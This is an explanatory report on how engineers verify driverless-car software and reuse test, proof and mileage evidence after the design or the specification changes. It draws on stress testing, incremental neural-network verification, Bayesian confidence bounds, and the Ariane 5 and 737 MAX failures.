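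A more ambitious substitute uses a second neural network to generate the images. It takes a distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The network under test has to estimate the distance from the picture. Engineers can state the specification exactly because they chose the correct distance. The winner proved that the network met the specification in 8 of 21 tasks, showed that it didn't in 12, and left one undecided. These proofs cover every picture that the generator can produce within a small range of inputs. They don't cover a lorry lying on its side if the generator never produces one.

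Rules of behaviour are also difficult to formalise. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project that translated three passages of the British rules for pilots into temporal logic, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must both turn right. They consider it infeasible in practice to translate the whole document, which has about 15,000 words. Some rules depend on terms such as "reasonable care", which people interpret according to the situation. In *Assured Autonomy* (2020), Topcu, Bliss and colleagues called the lack of clear and usable requirements for new kinds of autonomous systems "a significant bottleneck for verification".

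### Proofs written by AI

For conventional software, engineers can often write an exact specification, and the main obstacle has been the work of proving that the code meets it. For example, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the operating system kernel seL4 has only 8,700 lines of code, but verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

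According to the same article, language models could already write such proofs in December 2025 with guidance from human experts, and full automation was likely within a few years. Verification would then become affordable for much more software.

Language models make mistakes when they write proofs, but these mistakes do little harm. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model has to try again. Because the checker is a small program that people have verified separately, engineers don't need to trust the model's reasoning. They still have to make sure that the specification describes the behavior they want. For example, a proof that braking software never stops running because of an error does not show that it brakes in time.

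Proofs that took less work could help verify much of a driverless car's software. The BMW researchers checked each combination of faults separately, with at most two faults at a time. A general proof might show that the car reaches the right driving mode after any sequence of faults that the designers consider possible. Easier proofs would also make it practical to verify the software that calculates braking distances or monitors the car while it drives, and to write a new proof when that code changes.

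The same methods can verify the program that runs a neural network, for example by showing that it performs every multiplication correctly. But even if the program runs correctly, the car can still miss a pedestrian because the network's weights are unsuitable. A language model cannot prove that the network detects every pedestrian until someone defines what counts as a pedestrian in an image. Engineers can prove that the car stops in time if the camera reports a pedestrian at 40 metres, but they still need tests to find out how often the camera reports pedestrians at that distance.

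## Which evidence still holds after the design or the specification changes?

Every test result and proof applies to one version of a car and one specification, but manufacturers keep changing both. They retrain the network that detects pedestrians, extend the service to another city, or tighten a rule after complaints, and each change invalidates different evidence.

### What each change affects

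Corso and Kochenderfer describe the search for failures at the pedestrian crossing as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. The adversary chooses the disturbances. The model consists mainly of the possible states, the possible disturbances, the adversary's reward, and the transitions, which determine the next state after each disturbance. The car's own decisions are part of the transitions, because the next state depends on whether the car brakes when the pedestrian steps forward.

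New driving software changes only the transitions. A new road layout can change the states and disturbances, since a motorway and a crossing have different positions and road users. A new definition of failure or new disturbance probabilities change the reward, the latter because the adversary gets a higher reward for more likely collisions.

| Change | Part of the model | What engineers can do with old runs |
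|---|---|---|
| New driving software | Transitions | Simulate them again with the same disturbances |
| New road layout | States and disturbances, and usually transitions | Often nothing, because the old moves may not exist on the new road |
| New definition of failure | Reward | Keep the recorded movements and score them again |
| New probabilities of disturbances | Reward | Keep the movements and the scores, and change the weights |

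Changes that affect only the probabilities require the least work. Suppose pedestrians accelerate twice as often as the engineers assumed, with probability 0.02 in each direction instead of 0.01. The same moves still lead to the same collisions, so the engineers can reweight runs drawn from the old distribution. A ten-step run with two accelerations now counts as $2^2 \times (0.92/0.96)^8$, or about 2.8 runs. But reweighting cannot account for behaviour that the old simulation excluded. Corso and Kochenderfer's pedestrian never exceeds 3 metres per second, so their runs contain no evidence about someone sprinting at 6.

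### Lists of known failures

A search produces a list of disturbance sequences that made the tested version of the car fail. A changed version may respond differently to the same sequences. Corso and Kochenderfer simulated a series of cars whose blind spot is always centred 20 degrees to one side but narrows from 30 degrees wide to 6. The first car overlooks pedestrians between 5 and 35 degrees, and the last overlooks only those between 17 and 23. A collision with a pedestrian at 20 degrees may well happen again with the last car, but one with a pedestrian at 10 degrees probably won't.

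In another series, the cars are about equally good but have blind spots in different directions. If engineers replay the old collisions on a car whose blind spot has moved to the other side, they may see no collision, although the new car is no safer. Corso and Kochenderfer expect such cars to share broad failure modes, in this case overlooking a pedestrian in a blind spot, even when the exact sequences that make one car fail do not make another fail.

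Replaying old failures is a useful way to check a repair, but it is weak evidence that the new version is safe. A repair can fix the recorded cases and miss others of the same kind. For example, some of the reported incidents in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses happened after the company had installed a software fix.

### Failure rates and monthly releases

Standard methods for estimating a failure rate assume that the rate stays the same after the test. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that engineers who use these methods have to discard their earlier evidence after any change to the system or to the way people use it. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to road mileage and argues that it stops counting as statistical evidence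 as soon as the code changes.

This rule would make frequent releases impossible. It takes 275 million miles without a death to show that a car's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. If a company released new software every month and had to repeat those miles for each version, its fleet would need to drive 3.3 billion miles a year. That would take about 15,000 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's fleet, at just over 4 million miles a week, would need almost 16 months to test a single version. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would also cause about three deaths while testing each version, or 36 a year.

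Injuries are more common, so comparing their rates takes much less driving. Waymo's fleet drives about 17 million miles a month. At its published rates, it would have about 12 crashes with a reported injury over that distance, compared with about 65 for human drivers on the same streets. One month is therefore enough to show that a new version has fewer such crashes than human drivers, but not that it is as good as the previous version. A version that was a quarter worse would average about 15 injury crashes a month, but an unchanged version would also have 15 or more about one month in five.

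### How similar two versions must be

*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a 2017 blog post, argues that testing of one version still matters for the next, because each revision closely resembles its predecessor and goes through extensive regression tests and simulation. It adds that no single version will drive hundreds of millions of miles until fleets become massive. The post recommends that companies instead track each car's record and withdraw it if incidents suggest that it misses the safety goal, much as the authorities do with new drivers.

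This objection is reasonable, but it depends on what "resembles" means. The amount of changed code is a poor measure of resemblance. A programmer can make a detector ignore half the pedestrians it used to report by raising one threshold, and a complete rewrite can leave the car's behaviour unchanged. Engineers need a claim about how the two versions' failure rates compare before they can count old miles towards the new version.

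Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues examined what engineers must believe about a new system for an older system's record to support confidence in it. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior consistent with the engineers' beliefs. Suppose the engineers believe only that cars built with newer methods are usually at least as safe as cars built with older ones. In one example, a longer flawless record for the old car increases confidence in the new one only up to about 500 million failure-free demands, such as trips, and after that confidence falls.

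This is because the engineers' belief allows the old car to be exceptionally good and its successor to be worse. The longer the old car drives without a failure, the more likely it is to be exceptionally good, and the least favourable prior assigns bad successors to exactly those cars.

A stronger statement avoids the problem. The engineers must be able to say that, whatever the old car's true failure rate, the new version is at least as safe with probability $\varphi$. Confidence in the new version then rises steadily as the old car's record grows. Let $p$ be the highest acceptable failure rate per mile and $\varepsilon$ the engineers' lower target. If the old car had driven an unlimited distance without a failure, and the new one has driven $n$ miles without one, the guaranteed confidence that the new version is acceptable is

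$$c = \frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\varphi)(1-p)^n}.$$

Before the new version has driven at all, $n$ is zero and the formula reduces to $c = \varphi$. Even an unlimited perfect record for the old version therefore supports no more confidence in the new one than the engineers have that the change did no harm. If they are already 95 per cent sure of that, they need no further miles to reach 95 per cent confidence. If they are only 90 per cent sure, the new version must drive about 69 million miles without a death, when $p$ is the human death rate and $\varepsilon$ is a hundredth of it.

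Engineers then need a way to justify a high $\varphi$. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can only trigger a protective action. Unless the analysis contains a mistake, the new system fails only in situations where the old one also failed. This argument works well for a plant that can safely shut down at any time. On a road, an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision that the old car would not have had, so engineers would have to rule that out first. A high $\varphi$ is even harder to justify for a retrained network, because it may detect more pedestrians overall but miss some that the old network detected.

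### Proofs and safety cases

A proof about a neural network uses the network's weights at every step. Retraining changes the weights, so the verifier's bounds describe only the old network. The new network may well have the same property, but engineers have to prove it again or show that the difference between the networks is too small to matter. A proof also covers only the property that was proved. Proving that a collision-avoidance network reports "clear of conflict" for distant aircraft gives no information about its advice for close ones.

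General formulas still hold after more kinds of change. The formula $v^2/2b$ for the stopping distance holds whatever software the car runs. But if a new tyre reduces the braking rate from 6 to 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 11.2 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop instead of 10.5. The proof is still correct, but any claim that relied on the old figure no longer holds.

Any weakness in the evidence or assumptions beneath a safety case weakens the whole case. Jackson and colleagues describe a safety case as a chain of many links, such as the specification of the software, the physical properties of the surroundings and assumptions about how people behave. At the crossing, a new camera network removes the support for the claim that the car detects a pedestrian at 40 metres, as well as the support from simulations of detection and braking together. The braking proof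 still holds, but the top claim that the car is acceptably safe is no longer supported because it needs all three.

A safety case can also become outdated when nobody has changed the car. Fisher, Collins and colleagues write in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certification often assumes engineers can identify a finite set of hazards beforehand and that this set will stay the same for the life of the system. If engineers tested the car only around pedestrians and bicycles, their list of hazards becomes incomplete when electric scooters arrive in the city, even though the software is the same.

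### When the specification changes

Changing the specification does not change the car's behaviour, so engineers can often work out which results still apply without new tests. A proof that requirement $A$ holds for every input in a region $D$ also covers a new requirement $B$ on a region $D'$ if $A$ implies $B$ and $D'$ lies within $D$. For example, a proof that the car always stays at least 1 metre from a pedestrian walking at up to 3 metres per second also shows that it stays at least 0.8 metres from one walking at up to 2 metres per second. The proof does not cover a required gap of 1.5 metres or a pedestrian running at 4 metres per second.

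Known failures follow the opposite pattern, since a run that breaks a lenient rule also breaks a stricter one:

| Change in the specification | Existing proof | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter requirement | Engineers need a new proof | Still a failure |
| More lenient requirement | Still valid | May now be acceptable |
| Wider range of conditions | Covers only the old range | Still a failure |
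| Narrower range of conditions | Still valid | Counts only if its conditions remain in the range |

Failure rates do not follow these rules, because a narrower range of conditions can have a higher failure rate. The car in the earlier example fails about 1.2 times per million scenarios, mostly when a child runs into the road. In 90 per cent of its scenarios it only follows other traffic and almost never fails. If the operator uses the car only for the other 10 per cent, the rate rises to about 11 per million. A proof for all the old conditions would still apply, but the measured rate would be about a ninth of the new one.

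### Raising the required gap from 1.0 to 1.5 metres

Suppose the rule at the crossing changes so that the car must stay at least 1.5 metres from the pedestrian instead of 1.0. The engineers have 10,000 simulated runs, drawn with disturbances as frequent as in reality, and recorded the smallest gap in each:

| Smallest gap | Runs | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.0 metre | 20 | Fail | Fail |
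| 1.0 to under 1.5 metres | 60 | Pass | Fail |
| 1.5 metres or more | 9,920 | Pass | Pass |

The estimated failure rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent, and the engineers do not have to simulate anything again. If they had recorded only "pass" or "fail", they would have to repeat all 9,980 passing runs. Positions must also be recorded often enough to capture the smallest gap. At 11.2 metres per second, a car moves 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second, so with ten records per second the smallest gap could fall between two of them. If the limit went back from 1.5 to 1.0 metres and the simulator had stopped each run at the first gap below 1.5 metres, the engineers would not know whether the car would have come closer.

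Runs from a search are less useful. A search for gaps below 1.0 metre concentrates on pedestrians who step in front of the car. Suppose the car also passes people waiting at the kerb at a distance of 1.2 metres. The old rule allowed this, so the search rarely sampled it, but under the new rule every such pass is a failure. If these passes occur in 1 per cent of real runs but only one in 100,000 search runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 search runs contain none. The engineers would miss the most common failure under the new rule. If one example did appear, its weight of 1,000 would by itself raise the estimated failure rate to 10 per cent. The engineers need a new search or a fresh sample of ordinary runs for the new rule.

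Part of a branch-and-bound proof of the old rule may be reusable if the verifier stored the lower bound on the safety margin for each case. The new rule reduces every margin by 0.5 metres. A case whose bound was 0.7 metres is still proved safe, but one whose bound was 0.2 metres needs to be checked again.

The extra half metre hardly affects the braking argument. To stop 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian, the car needs 12.0 metres instead of 11.5, far less than the 40 metres at which it is meant to detect people. The change matters much more for the pedestrian at the kerb, whom the car passes without stopping. To meet the new rule there, the engineers have to change the steering or the speed. This changes the driving software, so the rescored runs apply only to the old version.

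### Ariane 5: old software on a new trajectory

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had flown without this failure.

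One calculation converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed far below that limit during the roughly 40 seconds of flight in which the calculation ran. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number became too large and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed the unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

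The engineers had looked for such errors and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning held for horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. The calculation had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the project had kept it so that both rockets would use the same software.

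The range of conditions had widened, and the old evidence covered only the original range. Nobody noticed because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the unit's tests did not include it. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real unit with a software model, partly because they considered the unit fully qualified already. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. This test was technically possible before launch and would have saved the rocket. Lions and the other board members also thought that a written statement of the unit's limits would have exposed the mismatch, and they recommended checking every hidden assumption about the software's input values.

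### Boeing 737 MAX: a more powerful function

On the Boeing 737 MAX, both the software and the situations it had to handle changed during development. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically lowers the aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. When Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in 2012, the system could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The stabiliser can move 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so the change cut the number of uncorrected activations needed to use up that range from seven to two.

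Boeing reviewed the hazard rating after the change and left it at "major", two levels below the most serious. The rating relied on pilots recognising an unwanted activation and correcting it within seconds. It did not adequately account for repeated activations, although MCAS could activate again five seconds after a pilot's correction. A "major" rating also meant that Boeing did not have to do a failure mode and effects analysis, which could have drawn attention to MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and might have shown that the rating was wrong.

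Two of these aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and MCAS had activated on both flights. Boeing had originally designed the software for sharp turns at high speed, then modified it to reduce the nose's tendency to rise at low speed when the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle. In JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed the certification and found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety documents as MCAS evolved. They also found that the design reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without adequately examining whether they still applied.

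Information about the change also did not reach everyone who needed it. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told auditors from the DOT Office of Inspector General that they had not known this. The auditors concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process and still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

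Investigators disagreed about whether certifying the 737 MAX as a new aircraft would have helped. The FAA had certified it as a modified 737, so Boeing had to reassess only the changed parts and the areas they affected. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* argued that this led designers to treat MCAS as a separate addition and to examine its effects on other systems and on the pilots too narrowly. It said that certification as a new aircraft might have revealed more. Experts told an earlier government committee that it would not have produced closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. That committee still wanted future reviews to examine how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft and how several changes add up over time.

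## How can results from an old version be reused for a new one?

When engineers change a car, they still have the search program they trained on the old version, the proofs about the old version's neural networks and the old version's driving record. These can reduce the work on the new version, but the risks differ. A poor starting point can slow down a proof but doesn't make it wrong, whereas interpreting the driving record too generously can lead engineers to release a dangerous car.

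### Starting from earlier searches

In Corso and Kochenderfer's version of adaptive stress testing, the adversary is a neural network. For each state $s$ and disturbance $x$, it estimates $Q(s,x)$, the expected total reward from choosing $x$ now and the best disturbances afterwards. At the crossing, the network outputs five values, one for each of the pedestrian's options, and a trained adversary picks the option with the highest value. The researchers trained each network for 3 million steps.

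The simplest way to reuse such a network is fine-tuning. The researchers retrained only the last layer of the network from the previous version of the car. This gave the search a head start, but in three of their four test problems the fine-tuned network ended up worse than one trained from scratch for the same number of steps. They suspect the unchanged layers had learned features of little use for the new car.

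A method called "attend, adapt and transfer" keeps the networks from all earlier versions and trains a new one alongside them. It combines their estimates as a weighted average:

$$\hat{Q}(s,x) = w_0(s)\,Q_{\text{new}}(s,x) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,x).$$

Here $Q_1$ to $Q_k$ come from the $k$ earlier searches. The weights add up to 1, and another small network learns to set them in each state. Suppose the old car failed to detect pedestrians between 5 and 35 degrees, and the new one fails only between 17 and 23. For a pedestrian at 20 degrees, the old estimates are still good, so the old network can get most of the weight. At 10 degrees, the old estimates are too high because the new car now brakes, so training shifts the weight to the new network.

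This works less well if the blind spot has moved from the left side to the right, because the old estimates are then wrong almost everywhere. Corso and Kochenderfer therefore added one transformation before each old network and another after it. In this example, the first could mirror the pedestrian's position, and the second could swap the values for "left" and "right". Engineers don't have to specify these transformations, because the adversary learns them during training.

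Two of the test problems used a grid game in which the system tries to reach a reward and the adversary tries to catch it. One had ten stages of a single system as it learned to play, and the other had equally competent systems with different walls and rewards. The other two problems used the pedestrian crossing. One had the ten cars with the shrinking blind spot, and the other had nine cars with blind spots in different directions. The researchers chose these nine from 30 candidates because an adversary trained on one did badly against another.

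These are the training steps each method needed to match a search from scratch:

| Problem | Weighted average | With transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, improving system | Up to half fewer | Slightly more than without them |
| Grid, different systems | More than from scratch | Up to half fewer |
| Crossing, shrinking blind spot | Over ten times fewer for some cars | About the same as without them |
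| Crossing, different blind spots | Often more than with transformations | Often fewer than without them |

The largest savings therefore came when each car was an improved version of the last. Both methods could also produce a better adversary than a search from scratch. But engineers don't always know which row of the table applies to them. They may think an update only narrowed a blind spot when it also created another.

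The comparison doesn't count the earlier searches, which is reasonable because engineers had to test the earlier versions anyway. However, the researchers trained every earlier network from scratch. A company that used the method for each release would have to build on combined networks, each containing its predecessors. Corso and Kochenderfer suggest compressing these networks, but they did not test whether the savings last over a long series of releases.

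They also measured the adversary's reward and left for later work which failure modes it found. An adversary can earn a high reward by repeating old collisions. If an update makes the car overlook people who step out from behind a van, the old networks hold no information about this failure, and only the new one can find it. Engineers would be wise to run part of the search from scratch, just as they mix plain sampling into importance sampling.

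### Reusing the case splits of a proof

IVAN, a program by Ugare and colleagues, saves the case splits of a branch-and-bound proof as a tree and uses them to verify an updated network. In their small example with four units, the verifier calculated nine bounds and ended with five cases. IVAN does the following with the tree:

1. It starts from the final cases instead of the undivided problem. In the example, this reduces the number of bounds from nine to five, because the other four only showed that the verifier had to split further.
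2. It removes splits that helped little. For each split, it compares the bound on the safety margin before and after. If the bound hardly improved in one of the two new cases, IVAN deletes the split and keeps only the splits below that case. In the example, it deletes the first split, which leaves three cases and therefore three bounds.
3. If a case is still unsettled for the new network, it splits that case further. In choosing the next unit, it favours those whose splits raised the bounds most in the old proof.

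IVAN recalculates every bound with the new network's weights, and the cases in the tree always cover all inputs, even after IVAN deletes splits. A badly chosen tree therefore slows verification but cannot lead to a false proof.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, which engineers do to make networks run faster. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch for networks that classify digits and small photographs, and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks. The largest speedup was 43-fold, in a case where IVAN cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 76 seconds to under 2. Easy proofs gained little or became slightly slower, but on the same network, the 83 properties with little or no gain took only 16 seconds in total.

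Rounding is a gentle change. To test larger ones, the researchers changed every weight at random by up to a set percentage. These are the average speeds relative to verification from scratch:

| Network | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 512 units | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, 9,508 units | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, 4,852 units | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, 6,244 units | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
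| Photographs, 6,756 units | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

With a 10 per cent change, four of the five networks took longer to verify with IVAN than without it. Ugare and colleagues consider even the 2 per cent change larger than the effect of rounding or fine-tuning. But a manufacturer that retrains a pedestrian detector from a new random start changes far more than that. Unit 17 may then respond to something else, so there is no reason to expect splitting on it will still help.

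If engineers change only the final layer, they can sometimes keep the old proof without recalculating anything. Suppose the property concerns a single output, the smallest safety margin over all cases is 0.6, and the values entering the final layer have a combined size of at most 30. A change of total size 0.02 in the final weights can shift the output by at most 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, so the property still holds. Ugare and colleagues proved this for the final layer only. A change in an earlier layer passes through all the later ones, so its effect is harder to bound.

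### New architectures

A split such as "the input to unit 17 is negative" makes sense only in a network that has a unit 17. If engineers add a layer or remove units, the verifier cannot apply the old tree. Even if the new network has a unit 17, that unit may be in a different place and have different connections. Ugare and colleagues therefore require the old and new networks to have the same architecture.

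Splits of the input can still be used when the network's architecture changes. "The other aircraft is less than 2 kilometres away" means the same for any network that receives the distance, however many layers it has. If the old cases cover every possible input, the verifier can reuse them and calculate the new network's bounds case by case. The proof would be as reliable as one from scratch, but it might not be faster, because the new network may be hard to verify at different aircraft distances than the old one was. Ugare and colleagues used input splits for ACAS Xu, but only with rounded weights and an unchanged architecture.

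Splitting input ranges works well for ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs. A camera image has thousands, so halving the range of one pixel barely simplifies the verification problem. A pedestrian detector with a new architecture therefore usually requires a new proof.

### Conflicts learned from earlier attempts

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse a different part of the verifier's work, the combinations of conditions it has already ruled out. For example, if the verifier shows that no violation is possible while the input to unit 3 is positive and the input to unit 8 is negative, it stores this combination as a conflict. In a later run, it can skip every case that contains both conditions. Once it has assumed that the input to unit 3 is positive, it can also conclude that a violation would require the input to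 unit 8 to be positive.

Skipping a case is riskier than starting from an old split, because the verifier never checks that case again. If the weights have changed, a skipped case might now allow a violation, and the verifier would report a false proof. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore allow reuse only if the network is exactly the same, the new input range lies within the old one, and every output that the new specification forbids was already forbidden. Engineers can thus reuse results after narrowing the operating conditions or relaxing the requirement, but not after retraining the network.

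If a change only narrows the property being checked, a completed proof remains valid without further work. Reusing conflicts therefore helps only if the earlier attempt ran out of time or found a counterexample. For example, a verifier might find that a collision-avoidance network gives bad advice when two aircraft are very close. If the engineers then limit the property to larger distances, the verifier can reuse the conflicts it learned before it found the counterexample.

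In one test, the researchers looked for the largest change to a picture of a digit that never alters the network's answer. This takes many attempts with different limits. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of pictures solved within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. In another test, on a controller for docking spacecraft, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. In that test, the verifier divided the input range whenever it ran out of time, so each part could reuse the conflicts from the whole. Similarly, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuse splits between questions about one unchanged network.

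IVAN's successors are more relevant for retrained networks. Elsaleh and colleagues name I-IVAN (2024), which also reuses successful splits, and a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, which prioritizes cases by how likely they are to contain a counterexample.

### Why an old failure rate is a poor starting point

Engineers reusing a driving record get overly optimistic predictions if they take what they know about the old software's failure rate as the prior for the new software. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) showed that this happens even if the new software is certain to be better.

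Suppose, for example, that the old software is equally likely to be good, with one failure per million trips, or bad, with one per 1,000. If the engineers assume the same two possibilities for the new software, 3,000 safe trips with it raise their confidence that it is good from 50 to 95 per cent. But the update may only have halved the failure rate of bad software, to one in 2,000. Bad software would then be more likely to complete 3,000 trips safely, so the same result would justify only 82 per cent confidence.

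### When more safe miles lower confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this mistake because it uses the least favourable prior that fits the engineers' beliefs. With two versions, each prior must cover pairs of failure rates, one for the old version and one for the new. The method also works when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, give an example of such a move. For each city, the engineers are 90 per cent confident that the car causes at most one fatal accident per 10 billion miles. Suppose they are also 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe in the new city as in the old one. They want to show that it causes at most one per 100 million miles in the new city, roughly the human rate. The least favourable prior contains only four possibilities:

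| Fatal accidents in the old city | Fatal accidents in the new city | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 billion miles | 1 per 10 billion miles | 85% |
| 1 per $10^{15}$ miles | Just over 1 per 100 million miles | 5% |
| Just over 1 per 100 million miles | Just over 1 per 100 million miles | 5% |
| 1 in every mile | 1 per 10 billion miles | 5% |

The car is acceptable in the new city in the first and last rows, so the engineers start with 90 per cent confidence that it is acceptable there. A single safe mile in the old city then rules out the last row. Nobody seriously believed that possibility, but the stated beliefs allowed it. Removing this favourable case lowers confidence to 85/95, or 89.5 per cent.

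More safe miles gradually make the third row unlikely, and confidence rises. Eventually, the record also starts to distinguish between the first two rows. A car with one fatal accident per 10 billion miles has only a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without one, but the nearly perfect car in the second row would almost certainly do so. An extremely good record in the old city therefore favours the row in which the car is unacceptable in the new one. Salako and colleagues' formula gives these results:

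| Safe miles in the old city | Confidence before any new miles | New safe miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 75 million |
| 1 | 89.5% | 81 million |
| 460 million | 94% | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 86% | 112 million |
| 50 billion | 10% | 516 million |

At its most useful, the old record reduces the new driving needed by more than three quarters. With these figures, its usefulness declines after 460 million miles, which is not yet a practical problem because even Waymo has driven only 271 million miles without a human driver. But the decline begins much earlier if the safety target is less demanding.

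*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven safely through winter scenarios. The engineers want to show that it fails in at most one of 1,000 summer scenarios. They are 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult conditions make up 9 per cent of summer scenarios and 14 per cent of winter ones. After 200 safe summer scenarios, the researchers report 84 per cent confidence that the car meets the target without any winter record, and 90 per cent with 1,000 safe winter scenarios. They estimate that these 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

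The two percentages appear too high. For the same beliefs, Salako and colleagues' formula gives 83 and 85 per cent, and a guaranteed minimum cannot exceed the confidence under any prior that fits those beliefs. The formula also implies that 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, so in both calculations a winter scenario counts for far less than a summer one. Under the formula, confidence peaks at about 2,200 winter scenarios and falls to 53 per cent by 20,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say the benefit of the winter record levels off, but their graphs end at 1,000 scenarios.

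### Unconditional improvement

The engineers in these examples probably don't believe that a nearly perfect record is a bad sign. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues rule out this belief with a stronger condition, which they call unconditional improvement. It requires that the new version is at least as safe as the old one with probability $\varphi$, whatever the old one's true failure rate. The second row of the prior for the two cities violates this condition, because in that row the new situation is always worse if the old one was nearly perfect.

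In terms of odds, their theorem on the guaranteed confidence $c$ after an unlimited safe record for the old version and $n$ safe trips for the new one becomes

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}\right)^{n} \approx \frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\,e^{(p-\varepsilon)n},$$

where the highest acceptable failure rate $p$ might be one per million trips and the engineers' target $\varepsilon$ one per 10 million. If $\varphi$ is 0.95, the odds before the new version makes any trips are 0.95/0.05 = 19 to 1, so confidence is 95 per cent. A million safe trips multiply the odds by $e^{0.9}$, or 2.46. The odds are then about 47 to 1, and confidence is 97.9 per cent.

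Without the old record, engineers who were 80 per cent confident that the new version meets the target would need 2.7 million safe trips to reach 97.9 per cent confidence, so the old record saves them 1.7 million trips. This figure assumes an unlimited old record, so the saving is smaller in practice. The theorem also assumes that the old version never failed, so engineers cannot apply it directly to a fleet with known crashes.

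### Is the new version really an improvement?

The result depends heavily on $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is 0.8 instead of 0.95, confidence is 80 per cent before the first trip and 91 per cent after a million safe trips.

Salako and colleagues discuss several reasons to believe that a new version is safer than the old one. If engineers remove a known fault, the new version should be safer whatever the old one's failure rate was. But corrections sometimes introduce new faults, so $\varphi$ can be no higher than the share of similar corrections that did no harm. Better development methods are a weaker reason, because although they make good software more likely, a particular old program may have turned out unusually well and its replacement unusually badly.

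Deliberately difficult tests can provide stronger grounds. Suppose half of all crossings in a test programme are rainy, compared with 5 per cent in ordinary use. If the car fails in one of 10,000 rainy crossings and one in a million dry ones, it fails about 50 times per million crossings in the test and about 6 times per million in use. Engineers can conclude that the car fails less often in use without knowing these rates, as long as they know that rain makes failure more likely and that rainy crossings in the test resemble those in use. This argument works well for known hardware limits, such as the range of a sensor in rain. For software faults it holds only on average, since a particular fault may affect dry crossings more.

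The winter and summer example has a similar weakness. Fewer difficult conditions make summer safer only if the car fails mostly in those conditions. If children play outside more in summer and the car sometimes fails when one runs into the road, summer could be more dangerous despite the better weather.

The condition is especially demanding for a retrained neural network because it must hold even if the old network was already excellent. Such a network has little room for improvement but can still acquire new faults. An average success rate over many updates may therefore be too optimistic for the versions with the best records. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also point out that some changes are meant to improve performance rather than safety. For example, a car that hesitates less at junctions may be more convenient, but that is no reason to expect fewer collisions.

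Engineers could try to estimate $\varphi$ from past updates. By the same rule as for safe trips, 59 comparable updates without a harmful one would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of such updates do harm. But engineers would have to establish that all 59 were harmless, and a month of driving by Waymo's fleet is often too little to detect even a 25 per cent rise in injury crashes. To judge whether an update had increased deaths, they would have to rely almost entirely on analysis, simulation and less serious incidents.

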